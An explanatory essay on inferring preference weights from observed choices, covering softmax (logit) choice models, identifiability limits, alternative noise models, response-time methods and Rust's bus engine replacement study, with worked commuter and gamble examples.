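# Inferring an Agent's Utility Weights from Its Choices: Rationality Assumptions, Softmax Noise and Identifiability

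## From a record of choices to utility weights

People's choices reveal something about how much they care about the things at stake. A driver who pays a toll to arrive sooner puts some value on time, and an observer who sees enough of her choices, at enough different tolls, can try to infer that value. Economists call this work discrete choice analysis and use it to forecast demand and evaluate policies in advance. Computer scientists use a closely related method, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because a machine that acts for somebody needs a statement of what that person wants, which people are often unable to write down. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that they arrived at much the same mathematics from separate starting points. One of their examples from economics is the Danish tax on new cars.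 The tax had hardly varied, so no past change could show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated car buyers' preferences from the cars they bought and traded under the existing tax, then computed what the same people would do under other taxes.

To infer utility weights, an observer needs both a record of choices and an assumption about how preferences turn into choices, because a person who wants one thing and pursues it badly can behave exactly like a person who wants something else.

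### A commuter and two roads

Suppose a commuter can drive to work by a free road, which takes 40 minutes, or by a toll road, which takes 30 minutes and costs $4. Minutes and dollars are the features of each road, meaning the measurable properties that enter the choice. Utility is a number for how good an option is by the chooser's own lights, and the observer assumes that it falls steadily with both features:

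U = −(w_t × minutes) − (w_c × dollars)

The utility weight w_t is the utility she loses with each additional minute, and w_c is the utility she loses with each additional dollar spent. The observer knows the minutes and the dollars and wants to infer the weights.

If the commuter always took the better road, her choices would reveal rather little. Taking the toll road every morning would show that 10w_t is larger than 4w_c, so that a minute is worth more than 40 cents to her, but it could be 41 cents or $41. Real people are less consistent than this. They often reverse themselves when they face the same choice again, and the share of reversals is substantial whether minutes or days separate the two occasions, as Strzalecki (2025) notes in *Stochastic Choice Theory*. The usual model therefore gives every option some probability, and gives better options more of it. Under the softmax rule,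 the probability of option i out of n is

P(i) = exp(βU_i) / [exp(βU_1) + … + exp(βU_n)]

The inverse temperature, β, measures how reliably the chooser picks the better option. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows without limit, her probability of picking the better option approaches 1. Statisticians call the rule the logit model, and AI researchers call a chooser who follows it Boltzmann-rational, after the physicist whose distribution has the same form. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) describes it as the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and reward.

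What makes the rule so convenient is the form it gives to the odds. Divide the probability of the toll road by the probability of the free road: the two denominators cancel and leave exp(βU_toll) / exp(βU_free). Take the logarithm, and the log-odds of the toll road are

log [P(toll) / P(free)] = β(U_toll − U_free)

For a toll road that saves 10 minutes and costs $4, the right-hand side is 10βw_t − 4βw_c.

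Now let the record cover several hundred mornings, with a change of toll partway through. While the toll is $4 the commuter takes the toll road on 73% of mornings. The odds are 73 to 27, and their natural logarithm is 1. After the toll drops to $2 she takes it on 88% of mornings, which makes the log-odds 2. The observer has two equations:

10βw_t − 4βw_c = 1

10βw_t − 2βw_c = 2

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 2βw_c = 1, so βw_c = 0.5. Putting that back into either equation gives βw_t = 0.3. Time is worth 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 dollars a minute to this commuter, or $36 an hour. The fitted model also predicts her choices at tolls she has never faced. At $6 the log-odds are 0 and she should split her mornings evenly between the roads; at $8 she should take the toll road 27% of the time. If her choices were very different, the observer would have to give up either the straight-line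 utility or the softmax rule.

Because the commuter chose inconsistently, the observer could calculate her weights from two tolls on the same side of her switching point, using the percentages to tell how far she was from indifference. Had she been perfectly consistent, the observer would have had to raise the toll step by step until she switched roads at $6. The calculation assumes that the difference in utility between the roads equals the log-odds of her choice, which is 1 at 73%. An observer who assumed a different shape of noise would infer somewhat different weights from the same percentages.

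### What the choices leave open

The log-odds depend only on differences in utility, so adding 100 to the utility of both roads leaves every probability unchanged. The observer therefore cannot tell from the record whether the commuter enjoys her drive or dreads it, because whatever the two roads have in common cancels out. To find out, the observer would need to see her choose between driving and something else, such as working from home.

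The second gap is more troublesome. The equations above delivered βw_t and βw_c, and no further algebra will pull β apart from the weights. Any of these three commuters would produce the same record:

| β | w_t | w_c | Takes toll road at $4 | Takes toll road at $2 | Value of a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 73% | 88% | $0.60 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 73% | 88% | $0.60 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 5 | 73% | 88% | $0.60 |

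The commuter in the top row cares little about time or money and chooses very carefully, while the one in the bottom row cares a hundred times as much and chooses carelessly. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) meet the same problem in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* when they try to recover the payoffs of two opposing players from their moves. A highly rational player in a low-stakes game looks exactly like a highly irrational player in a high-stakes game. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data and the model's assumptions would fix it uniquely. Here the ratio w_t/w_c is identifiable, but the size of the weights and β are not.

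This matters most when an observer wants to compare people. Suppose a second commuter takes the toll road on 62% of mornings at $4 and on 73% at $2. Her log-odds are 0.5 and 1, half those of the first commuter, so she too values a minute at $0.60. She may care half as much about her commute, or she may care just as much but her choices may be twice as noisy. A planner who wanted to give more weight to whoever cares more could not tell from these choices who that is.

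Researchers usually fix the scale by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on fitting AI models to individual users, requires the weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1. For the first commuter this gives w_t = 0.375, w_c = 0.625 and β = 0.8. The convention is harmless as long as nobody forgets that β depends on the units. If the observer records tolls in cents, the product for money becomes 0.005 per cent of toll, the two products add up to 0.305, and β becomes 0.305 although the commuter's choices are the same. Pitis writes that any claim about the right temperature "is vacuous without fixing the reward scale". Setting w_c = 1 has a more natural meaning, because it measures utility in dollars. Then w_t is $0.60 and β is 0.5 per dollar.

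A wrong guess about the scale does limited damage. Virk and colleagues fix the length of the weight vector, and in simulations they varied the assumed length from a tenth of the true length to ten times it. The estimated temperature (the inverse of β) was off by the same proportion, but the accuracy of the weights' relative sizes changed little.

Even the ratio can be recovered only if the choices on offer are varied enough. Suppose the second toll road had saved 5 minutes for $2 instead of 10 minutes for $2. This is half the first offer, so its log-odds must be 0.5 whatever the weights are, and the second equation repeats the first. Products of 0.3 for time and 0.5 for money would fit, but so would 0.5 and 1, which value a minute at 50 cents instead of 60. *The Missing Coefficients* gives the general condition that the differences in features between the options must point in as many independent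 directions as there are weights to estimate.

A feature missing from the model can cause a similar error. Perhaps the toll road is also the prettier drive, which adds a fixed amount to its log-odds every morning. If that amount is 1, accounting for it in the two equations gives βw_t = 0.2 instead of 0.3, and a minute is worth only 40 cents. The estimate for money does not change, because the toll varied in the record while the scenery was the same every morning. The observer cannot tell a liking for the view from a liking for speed, because both toll offers saved the same 10 minutes. A third offer that saved 20 minutes would separate the two.

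### Where the softmax rule comes from

The rule has several independent origins, which is why *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) calls it the Luce–McFadden–Boltzmann rule. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce was the first to reach it in the study of choice. He derived the formula in 1959, as Train (2010) recounts in *Logit*, from a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the odds between two options stay the same when other options are added or removed. If the commuter takes the toll road three times as often as the free road, she should still do so after a third road opens, however many trips the new road draws from the other two.

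Pitis gives a modern version of a short argument that leads from this condition to the exponential. Suppose that the odds between any two options depend only on the difference between their utilities, through some increasing function ψ. With three options, the odds of the first against the second, multiplied by the odds of the second against the third, must equal the odds of the first against the third. The corresponding utility differences add, so ψ must turn sums into products, ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), and the only increasing functions that do this are the exponentials exp(βd). The argument needs the third option because with two roads there are no odds to multiply, and any increasing function of the difference would satisfy the condition. Converting the commuter's 73% into a log-odds of 1 was therefore the observer's choice.

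The economist Daniel McFadden derived the formula from the opposite assumption, that people do maximize. In a random utility model, the chooser picks the option with the highest total U_i + ε_i, where U_i is the option's utility and ε_i is a further term that the chooser knows but the observer does not. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had proposed such a model in 1927, with ε_i following a normal distribution (a bell curve). McFadden used the Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer right tail, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−e^(−βx)).

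To see how softmax follows, write X_i for the total U_i + ε_i and a_i for exp(βU_i). Shifting the Gumbel distribution by U_i gives

Prob(X_i < x) = exp(−a_i e^(−βx))

Option i wins with a total of x when all its rivals fall below x. If the terms are independent, the probability of that is the product of one such expression for each rival, and in the product the a's in the exponents add up. Multiply by the probability density of X_i at x, which is βa_i e^(−βx) exp(−a_i e^(−βx)), and write A for the sum of all the a's, the one for option i included. The chance that i wins at any total whatever is then

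P(i) = ∫ βa_i e^(−βx) exp(−A e^(−βx)) dx = a_i / A

Substituting t = e^(−βx) gives the integral's value, a_i / A, which is the softmax rule. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, reports the converse, that among independent and identically distributed noise terms only this distribution (which he calls Weibull) gives Luce's formula. Pitis, following a 1977 result of John Yellott, adds that there must be at least three options.

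On this account, β describes the observer's ignorance. According to the committee's background paper for McFadden's Nobel Prize in 2000, β is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the unseen terms. For a Gumbel distribution, that standard deviation is about 1.28/β. The commuter's β is 0.5 per dollar, so the unseen reasons for or against each road have a standard deviation of roughly $2.57.

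### Unseen reasons or mistakes

The commuter takes the free road on 27% of mornings when the toll is $4, although the toll road leaves her $2 better off on average, with her time valued at 60 cents a minute. In McFadden's account, she still picks the better road for her on those mornings, because she has heard of an accident on the toll road, for example, or wants to stop at a shop on the free one. The percentages may also reflect differences between people rather than one person's changes of mind. McFadden points out that a single subject who draws a new utility function for each choice is formally equivalent to a population with fixed but differing tastes, from which the researcher picks someone at random each time.

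The other reading is that she makes mistakes. *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness* (Ke, 2018) models a chooser who has one true preference but sometimes fails to act on it, and shows that softmax is the special case in which a particular measure of her error-proneness is constant. The two readings are observationally equivalent (they predict exactly the same choices), but they can disagree sharply about what would be good for her.

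Suppose the city closes the free road. If her free-road mornings were mistakes, she has been getting $2 relative to the free road on 73% of mornings and nothing on the rest, an average of $1.46. The closure raises this to $2, a gain of 54 cents a trip. If she had reasons for taking the free road, the average value of choosing freely is higher, because on each morning she takes whichever road is then better. Rawat and Rust give the formula for Gumbel terms with an average of zero as (1/β) times the logarithm of the sum of exp(βU_i) over the options. Here that is 2 × log(1 + e), or $2.63. The closure leaves her with $2, so she loses 63 cents a trip. More route choices of the same kind could never show which figure is right. The observer would have to ask her, or find out what was different about the mornings when she took the free road.

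In both accounts, departures from the better road are random. A commuter who regularly overlooked tolls that arrive on a monthly bill would instead err consistently in one direction, and this bias would appear in the softmax calculation as a low weight on money. Such a bias is plausible. McFadden observed in Access Magazine in 2002 that people respond more to out-of-pocket costs, such as parking charges, than to indirect ones, such as the depreciation of the car.

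The same article describes the test that made the method well known. In the early 1970s, before the BART rail system opened around San Francisco, McFadden's team surveyed commuters, estimated their weights on factors such as travel time and cost, and forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips. The official forecast was about 15%. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden judged that the team had been "right for the wrong reasons" to some extent, because the models overestimated both how willing people were to walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus. Errors in several weights can offset one another, so an accurate forecast of the total is weaker evidence for the individual weights than it looks.

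### Estimates from a short record

The example gave the commuter's exact percentages, but a real observer has to estimate them from a finite record. If the commuter takes the toll road on seven of ten mornings at $4 and nine of ten at $2, the same two equations give 53 cents as the value of a minute. If she takes it on six mornings at $4 instead of seven, they give 45 cents. An estimate that changes this much with one morning should come with a measure of its uncertainty, and Bayesian statistics is the usual way to provide one.

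The likelihood of a set of weights is the probability that the softmax rule gives to the whole record if those weights are correct. For products of 0.3 and 0.5 and the record of seven out of ten and nine out of ten, the likelihood is 0.73⁷ × 0.27³ × 0.88⁹ × 0.12. The prior is a probability distribution over weights describing what the observer believed before seeing any choices. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood for every possible set of weights, then rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior, which is what the observer should believe after seeing the choices.

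The prior strongly affects the estimate when the record is short. If the commuter took the toll road on all twenty mornings, the likelihood would keep rising as the weights grew, so it would have no peak at a finite value. A prior that treats enormous weights as improbable gives the posterior a finite peak. The prior also determines the estimate where the data can't. The likelihood depends only on the products βw_t and βw_c, so any confidence in an estimate of β alone comes from the prior or from a convention about scale.

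A computer can tabulate the posterior on a grid when there are two weights, but not when there are dozens. Researchers may then search for the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the single set of weights at which the posterior is highest. This is fast, but it doesn't show how many other sets fit almost as well. Or they may use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the space of possible weights. The walk's rules make it visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so a long list of its stops serves as a sample from the posterior.

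### Choices with later consequences

Many choices change what the chooser will face next. Suppose the toll company sells a $60 pass that makes the road free for a month. On the day she buys it, the commuter gives up $60 to save ten minutes, and an observer who looked only at that day would conclude that money means almost nothing to her. The purchase makes sense only if the observer also counts the tolls she won't pay later.

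The standard description of such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states (she has a pass or she does not), actions, and the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to each next state. A reward function r(s, a) gives the utility that she receives at once from action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the value of a reward with each further step of delay. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The Q-value of an action counts its later consequences as well as its immediate reward:

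Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the average value of the state that comes next)

Rawat and Rust show that if a new, independent Gumbel term is added to the value of every action at every step, the action probabilities again follow the softmax rule, with Q-values in place of utilities. The chooser never randomizes, but her actions look random to an observer who can't see everything she sees. Inferring her weights is harder than in the two-road example because a Q-value depends on the weights through everything that might happen after the action. With the standard method, the observer has to solve the whole decision problem separately for each candidate set of weights, as the chooser would if she had those weights.

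Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the inverse problem to machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the demonstrator maximized reward perfectly, without noise. The central difficulty was what they called degeneracy, meaning that any given policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. In the simplest case, a reward that is the same for every action in every state makes all policies equally good, so it fits any behaviour. To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell used a rule of thumb, looking for one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible.

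## Choices between gambles, and near-duplicate options: how the shape of the noise changes the answer

A different shape of noise would have changed the commuter's estimated 60 cents a minute only somewhat. The shape matters more for choices between gambles, where the observer wants to know how much a person dislikes risk. Under softmax noise, a very cautious person can look just like a mildly cautious one.

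### One percentage, two levels of risk aversion

Economists usually assume that people value a gamble at its expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A common utility function for x dollars is

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r)

where r measures risk aversion. At r = 0 utility rises in step with money, so only the average payoff counts. As r grows, each further dollar adds less than the one before, and a possible gain counts for less against a possible loss. (At r = 1 the formula breaks down and the natural logarithm takes its place.)

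A person chooses by softmax with β = 1 between $5 for sure and a gamble that pays $10 or $1 with equal probability. The second column below gives the sure amount she would find as good as the gamble, and the third gives the utility of $5 minus the expected utility of the gamble.

| r | Gamble is worth | Utility advantage of $5 | Takes $5, noise in utility | Takes $5, noise in r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
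| 0 | $5.50 | −0.50 | 38% | 44% |
| 0.5 | $4.33 | 0.31 | 58% | 57% |
| 1 | $3.16 | 0.46 | 61% | 69% |
| 2.3 | $1.64 | 0.31 | 58% | 89% |
| 3 | $1.41 | 0.23 | 56% | 94% |

Under softmax (the fourth column) she takes the safe $5 more often as r rises to about 1, then less often. An observer who sees her take it 58% of the time can't tell whether r is 0.5 or 2.3, even though she would want $4.33 to give up the gamble at the first value and only $1.64 at the second. If she takes the $5 on 80% of occasions, no value of r fits.

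This happens because utility differences shrink as r grows, while the noise stays the same size. Going from $1 to $10 adds 9 units of utility at r = 0, 2.3 units at r = 1 and only half a unit at r = 3. A very risk-averse person still ranks the $5 well above the gamble, but the utility gap is small relative to the noise, so the model predicts that she chooses almost at random. Larger stakes make this worse. If every amount is a hundred times larger, the turning point moves down to about r = 0.4, and the model predicts that a person with r = 3 splits her choices evenly between a sure $500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $100. That behavior is implausible for someone so averse to risk.

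Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) showed in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (revised version published in the Journal of Political Economy, 2018) that the reversal is general. One gamble is riskier than another, in their sense, if only people with low risk aversion prefer it. When independent, identically distributed noise is added to the expected utilities of any such pair, the probability of choosing the riskier gamble starts to rise again beyond some level of r. This holds for both the utility function above and the other standard one, and for both normal and Gumbel noise. As the payoffs grow, the turning point falls towards the level of r at which the two gambles are equally good.

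More varied choices help reduce the ambiguity. If the sure option is $2 instead of $5, the person with r = 0.5 takes it 21% of the time and the person with r = 2.3 takes it 52% of the time. But variety doesn't remove the tendency towards low estimates, because the model still can't predict the consistently safe choices that very risk-averse people make.

To fix this, Apesteguia and Ballester put the randomness in r itself. For each choice, the chooser draws a slightly different level of risk aversion and then picks the better option for that level without error. She picks the $5 over the gamble whenever the drawn r exceeds 0.22, which happens more often when her typical r is higher. The last column of the table, which uses logistic noise with a scale of 1, therefore rises throughout.

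They compared the two models on an experiment with 253 people. The estimate of r was 0.66 with noise in utility and 0.75, or 14% higher, with noise in r. Among the most risk-averse subjects, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87, a gap of 28%. The same reversal can occur in choices between earlier and later payments, but the estimates of impatience hardly differed (0.27 and 0.26) because the reversal starts only at levels of impatience far above those of the subjects. Apesteguia and Ballester (2024) have since extended the approach to a joint model of risk and time preferences.

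Noise in r alone cannot explain a choice of $4 over $5, because everyone prefers $5 whatever their risk aversion. The model gives that choice zero probability, so a single instance in the record, perhaps from a subject who pressed the wrong key, makes the likelihood zero for every value of r. An observer who uses the model therefore also has to allow for slips.

### What a costly mistake does to the estimate

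The simplest model of a slip gives the chooser a fixed chance of taking the worse option, however much worse it is. Probit noise, which is the normal distribution that Thurstone used, goes to the other extreme and makes very costly mistakes almost impossible. Softmax lies between the two. All three can fit a commuter who takes the worse road on 27% of mornings when it leaves her $2 worse off, but they disagree about larger sums:

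| Cost of the mistake | Fixed slip | Softmax | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| $4 | 27% | 12% | 11% |
| $8 | 27% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| $16 | 27% | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 2 million |

Softmax and probit are nearly the same at low stakes, and telling them apart there would take a very long record of choices, but at high stakes the difference considerably affects what an observer learns from a single odd choice.

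Suppose the observer wants to estimate V, the dollar value that the commuter puts on the ten minutes she saves. She takes the toll road on 73 of 100 mornings when the toll is $4 and on 27 of 100 when it is $8, so by symmetry the estimate of V is $6, midway between the two tolls. Then one morning the toll jumps to $30 and she pays it, perhaps because she missed the sign. The observer adds this choice to the record and estimates V again with the same noise level.

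Under softmax the estimate rises to $6.05. It would rise by the same 5 cents if the toll were $60, because the logarithm of a small softmax probability falls linearly with the cost of the mistake, so its slope is the same at both tolls. One very large mistake has the same effect as one more toll-road trip on an ordinary morning. Under probit the logarithm falls with the square of the cost. The estimate rises to $6.22 after the $30 toll and would rise to $6.48 after a $60 toll, since raising V is the only way to make such a choice slightly less improbable.

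With fixed slips the estimate doesn't change, but it was imprecise to begin with. Any V between $4 and $8 fits the record equally well, because the percentages show only which road the commuter prefers at each toll, not how strongly. Assuming fixed slips protects the observer against odd choices but gives up the information about strength of preference that made it possible to compute her weights from two tolls.

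None of the three noise models is right in general. A normal distribution is natural if the noise is the sum of many small unseen reasons, and a fixed chance of a slip is natural if the noise comes from lapses of attention. Researchers can also combine the models, for example by adding a small chance of a slip to a softmax model.

### Near-duplicate options

Softmax's predictions also depend on how the observer counts the options. Gerard Debreu traced this problem to Luce's condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, in a 1960 review of Luce's book. Suppose the toll company builds a second road right beside the first, with the same toll and travel time. The commuter took the free road on 27% of mornings, and she should keep doing so because the new road offers her nothing different. But softmax keeps the odds between the free road and each toll road unchanged, so it predicts that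 she will take the free road on only 16% of mornings.

In the random utility model, the mistake is to treat the noise on the two toll roads as independent. Her unseen reasons for avoiding one (an errand near the free road, say) are also reasons for avoiding the other. This mistake also distorts the estimated weights. If she still takes the free road on 27% of mornings at the $4 toll and 12% at the $2 toll, an observer who counts three options will divide the toll-road trips between two roads, find lower log-odds for each, and conclude that she values a minute at 46 cents instead of 60.

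Two identical roads are easy to merge into one option, but it is unclear how similar other options must be before they should be merged. Economists group similar options in advance or use a probit model in which similar options have correlated noise terms. Both methods are hard to apply when the options form a continuum, as they do for a robot that learns from watching a person move. There are infinitely many paths from a shelf to a table, and nearly all of them have close neighbours.

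Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed a version of softmax for this case. The name LESS stands for Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections. The probability of a path is proportional to

exp(reward of the path) / (total similarity of the path to all available paths)

Similarity is a bell-shaped function of the distance between two paths' features, such as length or clearance from an obstacle. The width of the bell is fitted automatically to best describe how the available paths are spread out. If three paths have identical features, each has three times the similarity total of an isolated path, so the three together share the probability that one would have had alone. If all paths were equally crowded, dividing by the similarity total would cancel out and leave ordinary softmax.

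The first test was a choice of routes on a grid with an obstacle in the middle. Participants recruited online saw either one good route on each side of the obstacle, or one on the left and three similar ones on the right. With one route on each side, 47.5% took the left one. With three on the right, softmax predicts that the left route's share falls to 23%, and LESS predicts that it stays at 47.5%. The observed share was 41%, which differs significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the LESS prediction. However, only 37 people saw the larger set, so the data are also compatible with a moderate effect of duplicates. Participants also favoured one of the three routes on the right, which neither model predicted.

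Crowding affects inference through the softmax denominator. A demonstrated path with many near-equivalents has a low probability even under the correct weights, because its neighbours take up most of the probability, so the observer learns too little from that path. A path in an empty region has few competitors, and the observer learns too much from it. Bobu and colleagues simulated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model and tried to recover the weights with both. Each model did better on the data it had generated, so the practical case for LESS depends on whether people choose as it assumes.

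They then asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, in one task keeping it away from a laptop. Nobody knew these people's true weights, so the researchers measured consistency, meaning how little the posterior changed when the computer drew a different random sample of alternative paths for the denominator. In the laptop task, LESS was more consistent than softmax with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, but not with 300 or 1,000. When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, softmax was more consistent. They attribute this to a few demonstrations in empty regions, which dominate the softmax posterior and make it stable but not necessarily correct. Unlike softmax, LESS also needs features that capture which paths look alike to the person, including features she doesn't care about.

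### Response times in place of a noise assumption

All these models make an assumption about noise that choices alone can't confirm. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) state in *Time Will Tell* that if the noise may have any shape with an average of zero, choice percentages reveal no preference. Someone may pick x over y 90% of the time because x is usually a little better for her, even though y has the higher average utility because it is much better the other 10% of the time.

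They give an example with noise in the risk parameter, which is the remedy for the reversal described above. A lottery pays $20 with probability 1/20, and the alternative is $1 for sure. The utility of x dollars is x^α, with α varying evenly between 0.4 and 1.4. The chooser takes the lottery only 40% of the time, but the lottery's average utility is 0.05 higher than the dollar's. An observer who assumed symmetric noise would conclude that she prefers the sure dollar. But the average depends on how utility is scaled at each α, so the example is less decisive than it looks. Dividing x^α by α, as in the formula at the start of this section, leaves every choice the same but makes the dollar's average utility higher. To settle which scale is right, the observer would need some measure of how strongly she feels on each occasion.

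Response times may provide one. People take longer over close decisions than over easy ones, and psychologists have found this in judgments of number and colour as well as in choices about money. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume only that responses get faster as the utility difference at that moment gets larger. They prove that x has the higher average utility if, for every length of time t, the chooser has picked x within t at least as often as y.

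A record of 100 choices, 60 of x and 40 of y, illustrates the proof. If the condition holds, the observer can pair each choice of y with a different choice of x that was at least as fast. In each pair, x's advantage when it was chosen was at least as large as y's advantage when y was chosen, so the sum favours x or is zero. The remaining 20 choices of x all count in its favour. The observer doesn't need to know the shape of the noise or how response times convert into utility.

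In the lottery example the condition fails in both directions. When the lottery has an advantage, it can be much larger than the dollar's ever is, so the fastest choices are all for the lottery although most choices are for the dollar. The observer would draw no conclusion, which is better than drawing one from an unfounded assumption of symmetry. Requiring the condition loses little when the usual assumptions are true, because it recovers every preference correctly in data generated with any symmetric noise, including softmax and probit.

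An observer who assumes that the noise is symmetric can also rank options that the chooser never compared directly. If the chooser picks z over x slowly and z over y quickly, then x is closer to z in utility, and she should prefer x to y. If she picks z with probability p, the right measure of speed is the time within which she has made the fastest (1−p)/p of those choices (37% of them when p is 73%), rather than the mean or median time. With symmetric noise, the utility difference at that time is twice its average.

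These conditions can fail in practice. The link between speed and strength of preference has to be the same for both options, so a habit or impulse that makes one of them quicker to choose would mislead the observer. Independent noise in the timing does no harm unless it systematically reverses that link. The observer also needs whole distributions of response times, which requires many repetitions of the same choice. The paper appeared in the Journal of Political Economy in 2021. Most later work in machine learning makes stronger assumptions so that it needs less data.

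The usual one is the drift-diffusion model from psychology. Evidence for one option or the other builds up over time, with a steady drift v equal to the utility difference and random fluctuations on top, until it reaches a barrier at +a or −a and the person chooses. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use two standard results:

P(first option) = 1 / [1 + exp(−2av)]

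average time = a × tanh(av) / v

The first is softmax with β = 2a, so β now measures how much evidence the person waits for. The observer can infer only the product av from choices alone, the same ambiguity that gave three different commuters identical records. But if choosing the first option counts as +1 and choosing the second as −1, the average choice is tanh(av), and dividing it by the average time gives v/a. The observer can then work out v and a separately from the product and the quotient.

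If two people both pick the better option 73% of the time, but one takes a second on average and the other takes four, the slower one has half the utility difference and twice the barrier. She cares less and chooses more carefully. This would show which commuter cares more, but the comparison assumes that the random fluctuations are equally large in both people, because the model sets their size to 1 by convention.

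Response times are most useful when a person nearly always picks the same option, because her choices then barely distinguish a strong preference from a very strong one, but her speed still does. Sawarni and colleagues prove that for linear rewards, the error of an estimate based only on choices grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while with response times it grows only polynomially. In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) fitted the model to 100 of each person's choices between smaller payments now and larger ones later, and predicted the next 40 with an average error of 6%. Including response times improved the predictions and made people appear more patient than their choices alone suggested.

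Large datasets for training AI systems usually pool single choices from many anonymous people. Choices alone then don't determine the average preference, because a person who feels strongly and one who feels very strongly each contribute one vote. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that response times make the average recoverable even with one choice per person, provided that everyone has the same barrier. They tested this on the same payment experiment, with 13,793 choices by 98 people. On a scale where 1 means the estimated weights have exactly the right proportions, their method reached 0.998 and the choice-only method levelled off at about 0.994. The gain is small, and the "right" proportions were averages of estimates from each person's choices. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*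 (2026) shows that models that adjust to a new person from a few examples can't do so for all possible preferences from choices alone, and that adding response times removes this limitation.

Whether this works for people who compare chatbot answers is still open, since the standard datasets don't record response times. MultiPref, which has judgments by 227 crowdworkers, does record them, and Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tried to use them in *ResponseRank*. Instead of the drift-diffusion model, their method uses only the order of the times within each person's judgments, treating faster judgments as stronger preferences. With simulated times, it matched choice-only training with 61–83% of the data. It did poorly with the real times from MultiPref, probably because they included the time workers spent rating the strength of each preference and giving reasons for it. Agreement among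 the four people who judged each pair was a better signal of strength, and raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points.

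## The bus manager's engines: estimating cost weights from sequential decisions

The commuter could compare her two roads one morning at a time, but replacing a bus engine is more like buying her monthly pass, because it costs a lot up front and pays off over years. Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided each month whether to keep each bus's engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) inferred the costs behind these decisions. John Rust, who later wrote the survey with Rawat, called this an "inverse" problem thirteen years before Ng and Russell's paper.

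Zurcher gave Rust monthly odometer readings and repair records for 162 buses, covering December 1974 to May 1985. Rust used the 104 newest, which supplied 8,156 monthly decisions. Zurcher replaced the engine in only 60 of those decisions. Across the whole fleet, the engines he replaced had lasted a little over five years and 200,000 miles on average, but he replaced one after 82,400 miles and another after 387,300.

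Puzzlingly, Zurcher replaced engines about 57,600 miles sooner on the newer buses (models from 1979 to 1983) than on the 1975 model, even though a replacement cost $9,499 on the newer buses and $7,513 on the 1975 model.

### The monthly decision

The state, m, is the mileage since the last replacement, counted in steps of 5,000 miles, of which Rust used 90. The two actions are keep and replace. The two cost weights to recover are w_r, the cost of a replacement, and w_m, the increase in monthly upkeep with each additional step. Upkeep includes maintenance, fuel, insurance and what Zurcher thought a breakdown would cost in lost goodwill, which isn't recorded in any accounts. As with the two roads, only differences matter, so Rust set the upkeep of a new engine to zero.

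Zurcher replaced engines at anywhere from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. If he had considered only mileage, his best policy would have been to replace every engine at the same cutoff, and the range is too wide for that. Even if he had followed a cutoff exactly, Rust could have determined at most one weight from it, because a cutoff is a single number. Rust could have added random errors to the cutoff, but then his statistical model would have assumed that Zurcher strays from the optimal policy, contradicting the theory that he optimizes.

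Rust instead put the randomness inside the decision problem. Each month Zurcher sees two shocks, one for each action, that the observer doesn't see. A failed component counts heavily against keeping the engine, and a driver's report that the bus is running smoothly counts in favour. Full service bays count against replacing it. Rust gave the shocks a Gumbel distribution with β = 1, which means that the weights come out in units of noise. The model is then

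Q(m, keep) = −w_m × m + γ × (average of V(m + j))

Q(m, replace) = −w_r + γ × (average of V(j))

V(m) = log [exp Q(m, keep) + exp Q(m, replace)]

P(replace at m) = exp Q(m, replace) / [exp Q(m, keep) + exp Q(m, replace)]

Here j is the number of steps a bus adds in a month. For the newer buses it was 0 in 30% of months, 1 in 69% and 2 in 1%. V(m) is the value of starting a month at mileage m, before Zurcher sees that month's shocks. The first three lines together are the soft Bellman equation. The third is the log-sum formula that gave the commuter's average benefit from having both roads open. Here it gives the average value of the better action, including the shocks. The last line is the softmax rule.

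### An outer search and an inner solution

For each pair of weights, the soft Bellman equation is a system of 90 equations in 90 unknown values of V. An observer can solve it by starting from any guess and applying the equations repeatedly, because each round multiplies the error by at most γ. But Rust set γ to 0.9999 a month, so halving the error could take almost 7,000 rounds. He instead used a version of Newton's method, which solved the system in about a minute on an IBM PC.

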